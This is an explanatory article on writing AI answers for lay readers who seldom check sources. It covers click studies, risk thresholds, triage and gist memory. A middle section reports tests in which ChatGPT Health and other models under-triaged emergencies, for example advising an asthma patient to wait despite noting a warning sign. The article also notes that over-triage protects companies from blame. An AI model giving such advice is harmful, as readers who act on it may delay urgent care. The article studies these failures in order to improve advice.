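# Designing AI answers for readers who will never check them

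## What readers do with an AI answer

An AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a question. People get these answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT and from search engines. Since 2024, Google has placed a generated summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages. Many of the questions concern decisions. In SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, which surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 for the health-policy organisation KFF, 32% said they turn to AI for health information and advice. Most of them are lay readers, meaning they have no training in the subject of the answer.

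Designing answers for lay readers means choosing what to include, and in what order, so that someone who reads nothing else can do the right thing. The field borrows from the study of how people use computers and from health communication, where researchers have tested leaflets, risk figures and warnings on the public for decades.

Two common safeguards, the caveat and the source list, depend on the reader to act on them. A caveat such as "check this with a pharmacist" works if the reader asks a pharmacist. A source list corrects a mistake only if the reader notices the list, opens a source, finds the right passage, sees that it contradicts the answer, and believes the source. A reader who stops partway is no better protected than one who never saw a list, and may be worse off, since citations can raise trust in a poorly supported answer. Anyone who relies on these safeguards therefore needs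 to know how often readers act on them.

### How often readers open the sources

The best-known figures come from *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a study by the US research organisation Pew Research Center. Researchers analysed all 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In April they reran the searches to see which ones produced an AI summary (12,593 did, or 18%) and which sources it cited. Then they looked at the next address each person had visited. People clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended the browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

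The 1% depends on how the researchers matched clicks to links. They counted only the first three sources in each summary, so they missed clicks on any others, and the summary they collected in April may have differed from the one the person saw in March. They may also have overcounted, because they credited the summary with every click on a link that also appeared in the ordinary results. They treated a session as ended after the person had left the browser for only five seconds. Changing these methods seems unlikely to raise the 1% to 20%.

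Google rejected the study. In MediaPost's *Google hits back at Pew report*, a company spokesperson called its methodology flawed and its set of searches "skewed" and unrepresentative of Search traffic, and said Google sends billions of clicks to websites daily. One testable version of this objection is that long searches and searches worded as questions produce summaries more often, and people might click less after those searches anyway. Pew's own researchers tested this with the same data. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) compared pages with and without a summary, controlling for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits. The differences remained. Pages with a summary had roughly half the odds of a click on a result. They also had about 1.6 times the odds of ending the session when the search did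 not open with a question word, but this difference was much smaller when it did. The researchers make no causal claim because the summaries were not randomly assigned.

The panel company recruited participants by postal address, a standard way to reach a cross-section of the population, though adults who let an app record their browsing may differ from those who refuse. Google may well have a point about the mix of searches, but a different mix would have to raise the rate many times over to matter to someone writing answers.

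Usage data from 2026 point the same way, but are rougher. Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* reports an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that 68% of US Google searches between January and April 2026 ended without a click, up from about 60% in 2024. AI summaries appeared on more than 20% of searches, and click-through rates were nearly 60% lower on those searches. SparkToro had to assume how searches divide between phones and desktops, left out Google's mobile search app, and did not work out how much of the rise came from AI summaries. Many searches also need no click, such as looking up the time in Tokyo.

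*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that The Washington Post ran on its own site in October and November 2024, with 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's search. The Post gave 10,922 of them an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual results. The others got only the usual results. About 14% of the searches with an AI answer led to a click on a cited article, even though these readers had gone to a newspaper's website and searched it, which ought to favour clicking. Clicks on the usual results fell by 21 percentage points, while follow-up searches without an article click rose by 11 points. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups, so the experiment did not reproduce the difference in ended sessions that Pew found. A click does not necessarily mean that the reader was checking the answer, since,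 as Lee and colleagues note, readers may click for more detail or to fill a gap in it.

Readers rarely click references even when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots, study each reply and evaluate its accuracy. They gave the students no instructions about references and recorded when they hovered over or clicked one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students often agreed with an answer without viewing its references, even on systems whose references were less accurate, and their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 on a five-point scale. Twelve students are too few to give a precise rate, and tracking the cursor misses anyone who reads a source's name and decides that it looks respectable. But asking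 the students to assess accuracy should have raised the rates.

### Why surveys give a different picture

In surveys, most people say they check AI answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025 who used an AI system at least once a month. Some 94.7% said they verified its answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods. Other surveys give lower figures, though these are still far above the click rates. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* cites an international survey in which 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), written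 on behalf of a publishers' association, describes a British study by the polling company Ipsos in which 34% said they would click at least one media link in a Google search with an AI Overview, and 26% said the same for ChatGPT.

Much of the gap may arise because the 94.7% is a share of people and Pew's 1% is a share of page visits. If each of 1,000 people reads 100 answers a month and checks one, everyone verifies answers some of the time, yet only 1% of answers are checked. Warren and colleagues also defined verification broadly, asking how often people took each of seven steps, including discussing the topic with a friend, colleague or relative. For someone writing an answer, the share of answers checked is the figure that matters, because a mistake does harm in the particular answer that nobody checked.

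People also overstate good habits. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) warns that its click-through figures are affected by faulty recall and by the wish to give socially desirable answers. The survey by Warren and colleagues hints at this too. On average, its respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they fact-check only when something seems obviously false, which is when an answer is least dangerous. One of the eight people the same team interviewed said that in a rush she would probably skip the sources because they meant extra work.

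Readers can also check an answer without clicking a citation, by running a new search, calling a sister who is a nurse, or questioning the chatbot itself. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies to checkable answers. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. That is much more than 1%, but the sample excludes everyone who read the answer and didn't reply, and one of its two sources consists of conversations that users chose to make public. Checking also varied widely. Among conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, the top tenth had rates above 70%. Users who ask the chatbot "are you sure?" are also relying on the system that may have made the mistake.

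Samira Gholami and three co-authors studied 4,394 desktop users and found that they visited more websites after using a chatbot, according to Search Engine Journal's description of their February 2026 working paper. Some of those visits may have been to check the chatbot's answers, but a list of web addresses can't show whether they were.

Limited evidence suggests that the people who most need to check AI answers are not the ones who do. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on reliance on chatbots, whether participants checked depended mainly on their own tendency to check, whatever the context. Among the other factors, existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor. Reeves adds that around a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode about once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves thinks habit makes people complacent,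 though people who are content with AI answers may also use them more. An answer that looks complete can also remove the motive to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment that logged link clicks and web searches, one participant had not verified an answer because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

Most people probably check AI answers now and then, but most answers probably go unchecked. A writer should plan for the reader who accepts the text without checking it.

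### Numeracy, risk and urgency

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. If an answer gives the chance of a side effect as 5%, a numerate reader can work out that this means about 10 people in 200, and that it is more than 1 in 50. Many adults would struggle to do this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) carried out the latest international measurement, the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, in 31 countries and economies. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that an average of 25% of adults aged 16 to 65 scored at or below Level 1 in numeracy, on a scale that runs up to Level 5, with shares ranging from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. Adults at Level 1 can handle common fractions and percentages when the numbers are explicit, the text is short and the solution takes one or two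 steps. Some adults also struggle with written text. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts the share with low skills in literacy or numeracy at 31% on average, and at 37% in the United States.

Absolute risk is the number of people affected out of a stated number, such as 3 in 100. Relative risk is one group's risk divided by another's. If a pill raises the risk of a blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the relative risk is 2, and a headline could truthfully say that the pill doubles the danger. In absolute terms, the pill adds one clot for every 10,000 people. A rise from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100 also has a relative risk of 2, but it adds 1,000 clots for every 10,000 people. Like the headline, SparkToro's "nearly 60%" omits the starting rate, so readers can't tell from that figure alone whether clicks dropped from 50 searches in 100 to 20 or from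 5 to 2.

Triage means sorting cases by urgency. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than a case needs, such as telling a man with crushing chest pain to book an appointment next week. Over-triage is advising more urgent care than it needs, such as telling a woman with an ordinary cold to go to an emergency department. Over-triage wastes the reader's day, may leave them with a bill, takes a doctor's time from someone else, and may teach the reader to ignore the next warning. The writer may not see these harms, and over-triage protects the writer from blame.

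### The standard for judging an answer

If most readers stop at the answer, it makes sense to judge it by what they do next, counting both those who should have acted but did not and those who acted unnecessarily. The same standard applies to a main-point statement, a chart, a caveat or a list of sources. Understanding matters a great deal, but as a means to acting well. Clicks, trust and satisfaction are not goals in themselves; Ouyang and Narechania's students were satisfied with answers they had barely checked.

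Data on what people did is not enough to apply the standard. In KFF's 2026 poll, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a health professional, and 58% of those who had asked about mental health did not. These figures combine people who were right not to see a professional with people who should have seen one. To separate the two groups, a researcher has to know what the right action was. This is one reason to give lay people invented cases with an agreed correct response, as a team at Oxford did in a trial of medical chatbots. The standard is also of little use for questions on which nobody will act, such as the date of a battle.

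In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an AI about a headache, and 50 of them need a doctor the same day. Answer A tells everyone who is worried to see a doctor today. Of the 50 who need a doctor, 45 go, and so do 400 of the other 950. Answer B lists the signs that call for a doctor today and tells readers without them to wait. Of the 50, 40 go, along with 60 of the others. Answer A therefore misses 5 fewer urgent cases than Answer B but causes 340 more unnecessary visits, so it is the better answer only if missing one urgent case is worse than causing 68 unnecessary visits.

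## Setting the point at which the reader should act

Choosing between Answer A and Answer B means deciding how many unnecessary visits are worth accepting to catch one more urgent case. From that number, the writer can calculate the action threshold, the probability at which the reader should act. The reader doesn't need to see the calculation, but if nobody makes it, the answer will describe a danger and leave the reader to guess how likely it must be before they should act.

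The writer first has to identify what the reader is deciding, which may differ from the question they typed. Someone who asks what causes calf pain after a long flight probably wants to know whether to see a doctor, and how soon. The two possible mistakes are staying at home with a blood clot and spending the evening in a clinic with a pulled muscle.

The writer then weighs these two errors against each other. Doctors do this constantly, mostly by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is very toxic, so a doctor wants to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before giving it. A writer has to express the comparison as a ratio, such as the number of wasted evenings that would be as bad as one missed clot.

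### Calculating the threshold

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this method to medicine in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that it also works for other decisions, such as whether to refer someone to a higher level of care. Such a referral is similar to an AI answer that sends a reader to a doctor.

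Let p be the probability that the reader needs care. Let B be how much better off a reader who needs care will be for seeking it, after allowing for the cost of the visit. Let C be the cost of the visit to a reader who does not need it. Among many readers with the same p, seeking care gains B in a share p of cases and loses C in the remaining share, 1 − p. It is the better choice when

pB > (1 − p)C

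Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the reader should act when

p > C / (B + C)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as 1 / (1 + B/C), with a different letter for the cost. This form makes it clear that only the ratio of B to C matters. A writer therefore only has to judge how a stroke compares with a wasted evening, without putting an absolute value on the stroke.

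Suppose a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit. Then B is 50, C is 1, and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If 5 in 100 readers with a certain set of symptoms need emergency care, sending all 100 prevents 5 × 50 = 250 units of harm and causes 95, so they should go. If only 1 in 100 needs it, sending them all prevents 50 units and causes 99, so they should not.

An answer that gave only the most likely explanation would be right for 95 of the first 100 readers but would still be bad advice. "It is probably nothing" is true of a 5% risk, but at this threshold it is irrelevant to what the reader should do.

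The same ratio applies to the headache example. Answer A sends 345 more people to a doctor than Answer B does, and 5 of them need to go. That is 1.4%, which is below the 2% threshold, so Answer B is better. A writer who thinks a missed case is 100 times as bad as a needless visit has a threshold of about 1% and should choose Answer A.

No experiment can determine the ratio, but it often doesn't have to be exact. Raising it from 25 to 100 lowers the threshold for acting from 3.8% to 1%, and the reader should act on a 5% risk in either case.

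### When the probability is uncertain

A writer rarely knows p precisely. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, depending on something the reader has not mentioned. If the reader must decide now, only the average matters, so the writer can use 5% without waiting to learn more.

The net gain from acting, pB − (1 − p)C, rises in a straight line as p rises. If B is 50 units and C is 1, acting loses 0.49 units at a risk of 1% and gains 3.59 at a risk of 9%. The average is a gain of 1.55, the same as the gain at a risk of 5%. This works only if B and C don't change with p. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail, for example when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent.

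The spread matters when the reader can find out more before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, and treats without testing above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between them, because the result can change the decision only there. In a worked example published by the National Academies Press, an abnormal result would put the probability of disease at 98% and a normal one at 76%. Many physicians would consider that difference too small to make the test worthwhile.

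A chatbot's question to the reader is a kind of test. The question is useful if the reply would separate readers at 1% risk from readers at 9%, because those risks lie on opposite sides of the 2% threshold. If the reply would only separate 3% from 7%, both are above the threshold, so the chatbot should skip the question and send the reader to a doctor.

Some people will close the window without answering even a useful question. In the example, asking first saves the low-risk half of readers a visit, a benefit equal to about a quarter of a needless visit per reader. If more than about 14% of readers leave without replying and then stay at home, asking first does more harm than advising everyone to go. It is safer to give the advice first and include the question in it, for example by telling readers to see a doctor today unless the pain started when they twisted their leg and both calves look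 the same.

Language models seem to differ in when they ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 invented patients, revealing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence about each. A model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another fact in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence. It made a diagnosis more often after receiving a fact it had chosen than after a random one (68% against 57%, a difference that could be chance), but it was not reliably correct more often. The researchers scored diagnoses, not advice on urgency, and the model picked its question from a list.

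### A sign, an action and a deadline

Readers can't observe a 2% risk, so the writer has to find a sign they can notice that separates people above the threshold from people below it. For the traveller with a sore calf, the sign might be that one calf is swollen or warm and the other is not, and the action is to see a doctor today. Readers remember the gist of a text better than its figures, so they are more likely to recall a short pairing such as "one swollen calf, doctor today" when they need it than a percentage.

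A sign is useful for deciding who should act if the risk is above the threshold for people who have the sign and below it for people who don't. Writers can easily forget to check the second group. Suppose 15 in 100 people with a swollen calf have a clot, compared with 1 in 100 without the swelling. With a 2% threshold, an answer can advise people with swelling to act and everyone else to wait. If the figure for people without swelling were 4 in 100, the sign would still identify the people at highest risk, but advising everyone else to wait would be wrong because their risk would also be above the threshold.

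The answer also has to cover readers who cannot check the sign, such as someone without a thermometer or someone who lives alone and has a rash on their back. If the average risk among these readers is above the threshold, the instruction for them should be to act.

The same method works outside medicine. Suppose a bank is suing a reader over a $4,000 credit-card debt, and the reader asks whether it is worth replying to the court. Replying will cost $200 in fees and lost wages. It saves the $4,000 if the reader has a good defence, perhaps because the debt belongs to someone else, and wastes the $200 if they don't. B is therefore $3,800, C is $200, and the threshold is 200/4,000, or 5%. A reader with a 1-in-10 chance of a good defence should reply, even though they will probably lose.

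Suppose the visible sign that the reader should act is a set of court papers naming them as the defendant. The chatbot should tell them to send the court a written response by the date on the papers. Advice to "respond promptly" omits the most important fact, the deadline, and a court may order a defendant who misses it to pay without considering their defence. If the papers give a number of days instead of a date, the chatbot should ask when the papers arrived, so that it can work out the last day the reader can respond.

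### Marking the threshold on a test result

Patients who look up blood test results online usually see them beside a standard range. A number just outside the range may need no action for weeks, even though it looks like bad news. Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, tried adding to the display the level at which doctors become concerned.

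Researchers asked 1,618 US adults to imagine finding three results on a patient website. One was for alanine aminotransferase, or ALT, an enzyme that a damaged liver releases into the blood. The first ALT result was 80 units per litre, slightly above the standard range, and the second was 360. Everyone saw the results as points on a line. For one randomly chosen group, the line had an extra mark at 160 labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here".

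Of the people who saw only the standard range, 56% said they would contact a doctor urgently or go to a hospital about the result of 80, compared with 35% of those who also saw the extra mark. For a slightly high result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, the mark reduced the share from 57% to 35%. It made little difference for a slightly low platelet count (50% without the mark, 44% with it). It did not significantly change how urgent the extreme results seemed, so there was no sign that it made people complacent about dangerous values.

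Another group saw coloured bands with labels such as "borderline high", and 58% of them wanted urgent contact about the ALT result. The labels did not have the calming effect of telling people where concern begins.

People were saying what they would do about imaginary results, and a third of them still wanted urgent contact when they saw the mark. The label also describes what many doctors think but doesn't tell the reader what to do at 170, or by when. Still, other research fits the finding that people mainly need help with results near the border. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a systematic review, reports that people often misjudged slightly abnormal results, and that no format in any of the studies changed how serious they thought extreme results were.

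Google's AI summaries of liver tests gave readers numbers without a threshold for acting. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that people who searched for the normal range for liver blood tests got an AI Overview that listed figures with little context and didn't account for the reader's age or sex. Google then removed the summaries for some of these searches. The British Liver Trust, a charity, had warned that a person can have normal results and still have serious liver disease.

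Correcting the figures would have fixed only part of the problem. A reader with an ALT of 80 would still not know whether to call a doctor tonight or mention it at the next appointment. A reader with normal results might cancel an appointment they needed, so the most useful sentence for them would have been an instruction to keep it whatever the results. Removing the summary took away some misleading reassurance but did not tell either reader when to act.

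### Advice, probabilities and false alarms

Once the writer knows the threshold, the answer could give the reader the advice, the probability or both. The best evidence on this choice comes from weather forecasting. In the dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), students played the manager of a road-maintenance company. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The threshold for salting was therefore a 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, chance of freezing. Students who did well received a few real dollars.

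In the first experiment, one group saw only the forecast temperature. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a decision aid's recommendation on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. The recommendation was always the best choice, so students who always followed it would have played perfectly. But the fourth group did not do significantly better than the group that saw the temperature alone. Its choices fell short of perfect play by an average of $293 a night, compared with $330 for the temperature alone, $223 for the percentage and $205 for the number of days.

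These figures come from students who began with the more accurate forecasts. The format made no difference among students who began with forecasts that were often far off, perhaps because they had already stopped trusting the information.

Near the threshold, students who saw a percentage did worse than those who saw only the temperature. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students should have salted, but those who saw a percentage failed to do so 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Apparently, 20% looked too small to act on. When LeClerc asked about their strategy, only two of the 155 students who saw a percentage or a number of days described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Most readers will not work out a threshold themselves, even when they have every number they need.

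LeClerc then explained to some students how the decision aid calculated the 17%, and to others why following its advice would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation improved their decisions or their trust. In a third experiment, students who received both the advice and the probability made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination keeps the strengths of both. But no group received the probability alone, so the experiment cannot show that the advice added anything. Students given both also still failed to salt on more than half of the nights just above the threshold.

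*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a separate experiment with a similar game that better supports combining a recommendation with a probability. Forecasts that included both captured most of the gains of each. Recommendations without a probability did worse because they implied a certainty that false alarms then undermined. A follow-up study found little evidence that explaining how the numbers lead to the recommendation could replace the numbers, which agrees with LeClerc's result.

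False alarms are unavoidable when the threshold is low. At a 5% risk, 95 of every 100 readers who follow good advice will find they didn't need to go. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used the salting game to test how people respond to false alarms. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants were moderately less likely to follow the advice when it included nine more false alarms, which made 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt unnecessary.

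For an AI answer, C should include the harm done when a needless visit makes the reader less likely to heed the next warning. This raises the threshold a little and counts against recommending a doctor in nearly every answer. The answer should also prepare the reader for a false alarm: "About 5 in 100 people with these symptoms need treatment today. Go now, even though you will probably be fine." A reader who goes and turns out to be fine then has no reason to think the advice was wrong.

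The salting game differs from reading an AI answer. The students made 120 decisions and learned the result of each, while a person with a sore calf decides once and may never find out whether staying at home was a mistake. The students also had only a few dollars at stake, which is far less serious than a blood clot.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and one of its stated purposes is to recommend how urgently a user should follow up with a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether it does this well. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They collected 960 responses by running each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variations, which differed in the patient's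 race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care. Three physicians set the right level of urgency for each case: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now.

When the physicians had agreed on a single triage level, ChatGPT Health did worst at the two extremes. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it under-triaged by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 responses (65%) to people who could have stayed at home, it over-triaged, mostly by advising a scheduled visit.

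In some cases, the model identified a danger in its explanation but ignored it in its final advice. In an asthma case, it described a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then recommended waiting a day or two, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, the researchers comment that the model seemed to be waiting for the emergency to become undeniable. Speech was a poor sign to rely on, because by the time someone with asthma cannot finish a sentence, the probability of an emergency is far above any sensible threshold.

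The model's stated confidence was no help in spotting such mistakes. It averaged 79% for correct responses and 76% for incorrect ones, and it did not predict accuracy once the researchers adjusted for case difficulty.

The 52% is a weak estimate of how often the product misses emergencies, because all 64 responses came from four vignettes about just two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. When the team added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. One reviewer also objected that the count of 960 responses overstated the size of the test, because changing the patient's race, sex or circumstances had mostly made no difference.

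OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The researchers' prompt required a single letter from A to D and told the model to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how much this mattered. Both tested general-purpose models, not ChatGPT Health, and their results support different conclusions.

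Five models answered 17 new scenarios. They chose the right level of care 64% of the time under exam-style rules and 70% of the time when they replied freely to a message written as a patient might write it. The difference was much larger in one asthma case, where three of the models recommended emergency care in 0 to 6 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter and in all 25 when they could write freely.

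The second study tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, and here free text did slightly worse. The table shows how often the models stayed within the range the original physicians had accepted, and how often they under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

| Message to the model | Form of the reply | Within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
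| Original wording, without the answer rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues give several reasons for the disagreement. Their first study changed more than one thing at a time and used different cases, including a more obvious case of ketoacidosis. In their second study, two language models acting as judges converted each free-text reply into one of the four letters, which lost much of what the replies said. Every free-text reply that counted as a missed emergency had told the patient to be seen the same day. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis case advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The judges scored this as "within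 24 to 48 hours".

That reply contains a visible sign, an action, a deadline and an instruction for people who cannot check the sign. It may well be better advice than a letter alone. About 60% of the free-text replies made the next step depend on information the model did not have. Neither team showed the replies to patients, so it is unclear whether patients would carry out such a plan correctly.

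The reply weakens the 52% figure considerably, but it does not show that the models are safe. The models wrote a new response for each format, so the researchers cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. The asthma case without test results scored badly in all four formats, although the clinician who reviewed a sample of the responses doubted that it was an emergency. A separate test of later models on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, also found under-triage. It occurred in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

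### Whose values set the threshold

A single threshold ignores differences in readers' money, fears and distance from a clinic. In the 50-to-1 example, a visit costs 1 unit. For someone without insurance who would lose a day's pay, it might cost 10. B then falls from 50 to 41, because a reader who needs care also has to pay for the visit, and the threshold rises from 2% to 10/51, or about 20%. A 5% risk therefore justifies a visit for the first reader but not for the second.

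People also differ in how bad they think each outcome is, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this to their formula for preventive treatment. In an invented example, a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of repeat clots. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take it if their risk of another clot is above 2.5% (2% divided by 0.8). The threshold rises to 5% for a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot.

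This is a good reason not to present one threshold as a medical fact, but a poor reason to leave the threshold out. Readers who aren't given a threshold must choose their own, and they may choose badly. Among LeClerc's students who saw a percentage and reported a cut-off, the average cut-off was about 31%, when the best was 17%. LeClerc sees the variety of cut-offs as evidence that people tolerate risk differently. That may be part of the explanation, but the stated goal of the game was to save money, so a cut-off nearly twice the best one looks more like an error than a preference.

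A writer who doesn't know the reader's circumstances can often still give good advice by calculating the threshold for a range of plausible readers. If the risk is 30%, both the insured and the uninsured reader should go, and the writer can simply tell them to, while at 1% neither should. Their circumstances affect the decision only when the risk is between 2% and 20%. In that range, the writer should recommend what suits most readers, give the probability, and name the consideration that could reasonably change the decision.

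The answer can also suggest a less burdensome action. If a free call to a nurse is a burden of half a unit, and the nurse can tell who needs to be seen, the threshold for calling is about 1%, whether or not the reader has insurance. In the ChatGPT Health test, mentioning problems with insurance, transport or work did not significantly change the recommended urgency, though the data could not rule out an effect. Keeping the urgency the same is defensible, since a clot is no less dangerous in someone without a car, but that person also needs to know how to get help without one.

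Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable doctors, too, would put the mark on a test result in different places, and that the right place depends on the patient. Their label attributes the judgement to "many doctors", which is more honest than an unlabelled line. The company behind an AI answer also has a reason to prefer over-triage, because it protects the company from blame. If the company counts its legal risk as part of B, the threshold will fall and readers will pay for the extra visits.

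## Stating the main point

A sign, an action and a deadline protect readers only if they remember them when they need them. The traveller with the sore calf may read the answer at the airport and look at the leg at bedtime. By then the traveller has forgotten most of the wording and remembers only an impression, such as "probably a strain" or "could be a clot". Psychologists call this bottom-line meaning the gist, and the exact words and figures verbatim detail. An answer can get every figure right and still leave readers with the wrong gist, so the writer should decide what the gist is and state it.

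### How readers remember and decide

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, is the best-developed account of gist. Suppose someone reads that a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 of every 100 patients. According to the theory, the reader stores the figure and, separately and at the same time, one or more gists, such as "it can cause bleeding" and "bleeding is uncommon". Because the memories are separate, a reader can remember the meaning after forgetting the figure, or recite "2 in 100" with no idea whether that is a lot.

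Readers usually forget a figure before they forget the main point. *Supporting Health and Medical Decision-Making* (Reyna, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) reports that simple gists outlast memories of arbitrary details. It also describes a comparison of older patients and younger adults who had read official safety information about medicines. The older patients were worse at recognising what the text had stated but better at recognising its gist, because they knew more about the medicines. They also believed they had read things they had only inferred. Readers mix what they already know, or wrongly believe, into what they take from an answer.

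People prefer to decide by the simplest gist that separates the options, even with the numbers in front of them. The simplest comparison is between some and none. If one painkiller can damage the stomach and another can't, most people can choose without figures. If both can, people ask which does it more often. Amounts matter only if that doesn't settle the choice either, perhaps because the riskier painkiller also works better.

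The theory is best known for explaining how wording can change people's choices. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Both save 200 on average, and most people choose the certain one. When researchers describe the same programmes by how many people will die, most people choose the gamble. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a 2026 replication study, gives the theory's explanation. In the first version, readers compare saving some people with possibly saving none, which favours certainty. In the second, they compare some deaths with possibly no deaths, which favours the gamble.

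This explanation predicts that the effect should disappear if researchers delete the words about the two-thirds chance of saving no one, because that removes the "none". Under prospect theory, the main rival, the deletion should change nothing because that outcome has a value of zero. Reyna counts the results of such tests in favour of fuzzy-trace theory, but researchers still disagree about why wording has this effect.

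People tend to compare risks as some or none, which matters whenever an answer says that a medicine "can cause bleeding". The reader may compare some risk from taking the medicine with no risk from not taking it, and decide not to take it.

### Which outcomes the experiments changed

In *Communicating information concerning potential medication harms and benefits*, Blalock, Sage and Bitonti (2016) showed 999 people information about an invented medicine, with its side effects in one of three formats and its benefits in one of five. One format in each set contained no numbers. People who read about the side effects without numbers were less willing to take the medicine than people who saw figures, but leaving the numbers out of the benefits made people more willing.

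Blalock and colleagues think the wording without numbers conveyed little more than "this can harm you" or "this can help you". An answer that says a drug "may cause bleeding" and "helps prevent clots" therefore gives the reader a reason to avoid it and a reason to take it, and the writer can't tell which will have more influence. The experiment measured only intentions, since participants said what they would do about a fictional medicine.

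Other researchers have used the theory to build BRCA Gist, a computer tutor about genetic testing for breast cancer risk. It is named after the BRCA genes, in which some mutations greatly raise that risk. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intelligent Tutoring System for Communicating Genetic Risk* (Wolfe, Reyna and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 410 undergraduate women, who were randomly assigned to the tutor, to text from the US National Cancer Institute or to a tutorial on an unrelated subject. The tutor improved comprehension. In a later field study with a more varied group, people with no more than a bachelor's degree learned more from the tutor than from the institute's website.

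People whose own explanations included more of the expected content also scored better on the tests. Explaining may have helped them learn, or those who had understood the material may have explained it better. Either way, reading an AI answer differs from a tutor's lesson, because the reader gets only a few sentences and isn't asked to explain them back.

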